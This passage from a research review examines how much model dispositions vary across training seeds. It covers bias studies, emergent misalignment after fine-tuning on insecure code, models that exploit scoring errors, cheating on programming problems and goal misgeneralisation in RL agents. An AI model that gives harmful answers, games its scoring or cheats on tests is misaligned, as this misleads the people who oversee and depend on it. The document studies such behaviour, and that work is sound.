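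Comparing each copy of BERT with itself before and after the short extra round worked better. The extra round lowered the average score from 0.42 to 0.26, and most copies improved, so the effect was clear (p = 0.001) despite the large differences between copies. This design is useful for testing an intervention because it removes the variation between runs from the comparison, but for the same reason it can't measure V.

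*Gender Biases Unexpectedly Fluctuate in the Pre-training Stage of Masked Language Models* (2022) reports that bias scores for individual professions correlated at only about 0.60 between pretraining runs. The overall distribution of scores changed much less once the calculation left out an unreliable adjustment based on a single sentence template. Neither experiment varied model size. The PolyPythias do vary in size, but van der Wal and colleagues doubted that their bias tests measured real differences.

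### Cognitive biases after instruction tuning

In *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning*, Itzhak, Belinkov and Stanovsky (2025) measured 32 cognitive biases, which are systematic departures from rational choice, such as preferring a treatment with a 90% survival rate to one with a 10% death rate. They compared a model's answers to neutral prompts with its answers to prompts with a biasing element. Scores ran from −1 to 1.

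The cross-tuning experiment combined two pretrained models, OLMo-7B and T5-11B, with two instruction datasets, Tulu-2 and Flan, and used three fine-tuning seeds for each of the four combinations. If instruction data causes the biases, models fine-tuned on the same dataset should show similar biases, whichever pretrained model they started from.

The models resembled one another more when they shared a pretrained model than when they shared instruction data. Itzhak and colleagues measured this with the silhouette score, which is 1 for perfectly separate groups and near 0 for overlapping ones. Grouping by pretrained model scored 0.104 and grouping by instruction data scored 0.028, so even the groups based on pretrained model overlapped heavily. Grouping by pretrained model also scored higher for versions of Llama2-7B and Mistral-7B that other developers had fine-tuned.

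Fine-tuning seeds had a moderate effect. Some biases were near zero with one seed and much stronger with another. The 32 bias scores, averaged over three seeds, correlated with those of the original developers' released versions at 0.49 for OLMo and 0.59 for T5. These correlations reflect deliberate training differences as well as seed effects, because Itzhak and colleagues updated fewer weights and used only a small part of the Flan data. They report that bias scores varied slightly more across seeds than MMLU scores did, but the two have different scales, so this is weak evidence about which is relatively more variable.

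This result only partly agrees with the refusal experiment. In both studies, post-training left much of the pretrained model's behavior in place. But OLMo and T5 differ in architecture, size and data, and each comes from a single pretraining run, so cross-tuning can't be used to determine what a second OLMo run would have changed. Itzhak and colleagues trace the biases to pretraining in general, while the refusal profiles suggest that a good deal may depend on the particular run. In their causal model, they also assume that fine-tuning randomness alters a model's answers without changing the underlying bias, and three seeds are too few to test this.

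### Misalignment after fine-tuning

Fine-tuning a model on a narrow task, such as writing insecure code, can make it give harmful answers to unrelated questions, which researchers call emergent misalignment. In *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, Schreiber and Goldstein (2026) tested for it in 12 open models with 4 billion to 671 billion parameters, using two seeds per model. They fine-tuned each model on insecure code and, separately, on secure code. A judge scored 720 responses from each fine-tuned model for alignment on a scale of 0 to 10, and they measured emergent misalignment as the difference between the average scores for the two kinds of code.

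Five models showed a significant effect with at least one seed. Asterisks mark significant results, and the last two columns are calculated from the others.

| Model | Parameters | First seed | Second seed | Standard deviation | Relative spread |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-30B-Base | 30B | 0.34 | 1.00* | 0.47 | 70% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 70B | 0.99 | 2.06* | 0.76 | 50% |
| Qwen3-235B | 235B | 1.02* | 1.21* | 0.13 | 12% |
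| DeepSeek-V3.1-Base | 671B | 1.34 | 2.29* | 0.67 | 37% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 671B | 3.06* | 4.42* | 0.96 | 26% |

For three of the five models, whether the experiment found emergent misalignment depended on the seed. The relative spread is smaller in the three largest models, but mostly because the average effect, which it is divided by, grows with size. The absolute spread doesn't shrink, so the decline isn't good evidence of self-averaging. Two runs give almost no information about variance, since the 95% interval for the standard deviation extends from 0.45 to 32 times the estimate. The estimates of spread also include evaluation noise.

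The second seed gave the larger effect in all five models. If the seeds made no consistent difference, one seed or the other would do this about one time in 16. That is weak evidence of a consistent difference, but a shared seed could give several models the same data order, and their results would then not be independent.

Some of the difference between seeds may come from timing. Schreiber and Goldstein tested checkpoints during the 40 training steps to find the last one without significant misalignment. For Qwen3-235B, it was step 24 with one seed and step 12 with the other. Comparing two runs at the same step can therefore mean comparing them at different stages of the same change.

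The test prompts can matter more than the seed. In *Aligned Data Can Induce Misalignment via Context Confusion*, Bakman, Yaldiz and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned four models on acceptable advice that becomes harmful in another setting, such as advice on selecting animals by sex. On questions about gender equality among people, misaligned responses rose from at most 3.4% to between 29% and 51%. On the standard eight-question test, the same models gave misaligned responses at most 1.8% of the time. In a similar experiment on privacy, rewording the questions lowered the rate but did not eliminate the effect.

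In *An Emergent Mirage* (Rao, Gong and colleagues, 2026), a 14-billion-parameter model trained alternately on risky and safe financial advice seemed to recover from misalignment after only 40 safe examples and then to resist becoming misaligned again. But the safe answers were much longer than the risky ones. After Rao and colleagues made the lengths similar, the recovered model could become misaligned again. An experimenter who draws a new data sample for each run should therefore check that answer lengths stay similar, or the effect of a change in format could be mistaken for chance variation.

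Varying the learning schedule made less difference. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) looked for schedules that produced better-aligned models at the same or lower training loss. The largest advantage shrank as they tested more responses, which suggests that much of it was evaluation noise. This result does not estimate V, however, because the schedules were varied deliberately.

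The broadest comparison, by Domingues and colleagues, used a single seed for each of its 104 models. They gave each model's harmless control the same seed and argue that training randomness therefore can't explain the difference between the two. This claim is too strong because the two runs train on different answers, and a shared seed need not affect both in the same way. Sharing the seed may still remove some of the noise, since the seed seems to control more in post-training than in pretraining.

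Attempts to correct misalignment can also have unpredictable results. *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment* (2026) trained models with known flaws to give more consistent answers. In models that exploit errors in their scoring, one version of the method lowered the misalignment rate by 27.7 points on average, but the standard deviation across runs was 28.6 points, and the rate rose in about a fifth of runs. R for this change is about 1, partly because zero is set at the starting rate, as it is for any measure of change.

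None of these experiments on emergent misalignment has enough runs of one recipe to estimate a variance usefully. The three Greek-reasoning runs by Kirouane and Petrocheilos are also too few.

### Reinforcement learning

Small game-playing agents need so little compute that researchers can train hundreds of them. In *Colour versus Shape Goal Misgeneralization in Reinforcement Learning*, Ramanauskas and Şimşek (2023) trained over 1,000, using about 40 minutes of GPU time for each. In the first experiment, 100 agents learned to reach a yellow line in a maze. The researchers then offered each agent two new objects, such as a red line and a yellow gem, to test whether it had learned to seek the color or the shape. The random seed set each agent's initial weights and training mazes.

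Most agents strongly preferred the yellow gem to a red line. When the line was green, many preferred the line and others preferred the gem, though nearly all could navigate. Ramanauskas and Şimşek trace this to how images encode color. Yellow appears in both the red and green channels, and an agent can learn to find the line using either channel. Among 100 agents trained against a black background, preferences between a red and a green line split about evenly, and many agents had no strong preference. These preferences explained 56% of the variation in how often the agents chose the yellow gem over a red line.

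The spread across agents is very large. An agent that ignores an object still steps on it about 20% of the time on the way to the other one. If half the agents therefore chose red 80% of the time and the other half 20%, R would be 0.36. The training task rewarded both solutions equally, so which one an agent learned depended on chance.

In another set of 512 agents, Ramanauskas and Şimşek found some with unique habits. One was the only competent agent to strongly prefer a white gem to a yellow line. A set of 100 runs would miss a behavior this rare 82% of the time. But they searched 22 measurements per agent for anything unusual, and such a search will nearly always find something. All the agents used the same network architecture, so the experiment can't show whether larger networks would behave more alike. *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning* (2026) covers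 over 100 training pipelines, but comparing pipelines measures the effect of deliberate choices, not chance differences between repeated runs.

There are far fewer repeated runs of language models. In Jose and Stastny's experiment on cheating at programming problems, the misalignment scores of the five ordinary runs did not overlap with those of the four runs that followed training on synthetic documents. This gives a p-value of 0.008, the lowest possible with nine runs, and is good evidence of a difference in means. The ranges suggest standard deviations of about 0.05 and 0.09, so the variance of the second group is about 3.4 times that of the first. With so few runs, the ratio would have to be 6.6 to be significant.

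Jose and Stastny first computed error bars by resampling test responses pooled across runs. Because this can understate the variation between runs, they repeated the analysis with one score per run.

*Why2Speak* (2026) trained a model three times with each of two reward rules and measured how strongly its behavior depended on its stated reasoning. The results were 0.046, −0.070 and 0.110 with a reward for accuracy, and 0.080, 0.110 and 0.063 with a reward for faithful reasoning. Comparing a single run of each could have put either rule ahead. The variance was about 15 times larger with the accuracy reward, but with three runs per rule the ratio would have to reach 19 to be statistically significant. R is of little use because the mean for the accuracy reward is close to zero.

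None of these reinforcement-learning experiments measured a disposition across repeated runs at several model sizes. *Correctness vs Efficiency* comes nearest, with three seeds at each of two sizes. Its accuracy on programming problems had a standard deviation of about 0.7 to 1.0 points at 7 billion parameters and less than 0.5 at 32 billion. The variance therefore fell by a factor of at least two to four, but with three runs per size, that fall can't be distinguished from chance. Accuracy is also a capability, whereas a tendency to write slow programs is closer to a disposition, and the experiment did record how often programs exceeded time or memory limits. At 32 billion parameters, with the strictest rule for filtering test cases, that rate was 17.3% with a standard deviation of 1.3 points, so R was about 0.006.
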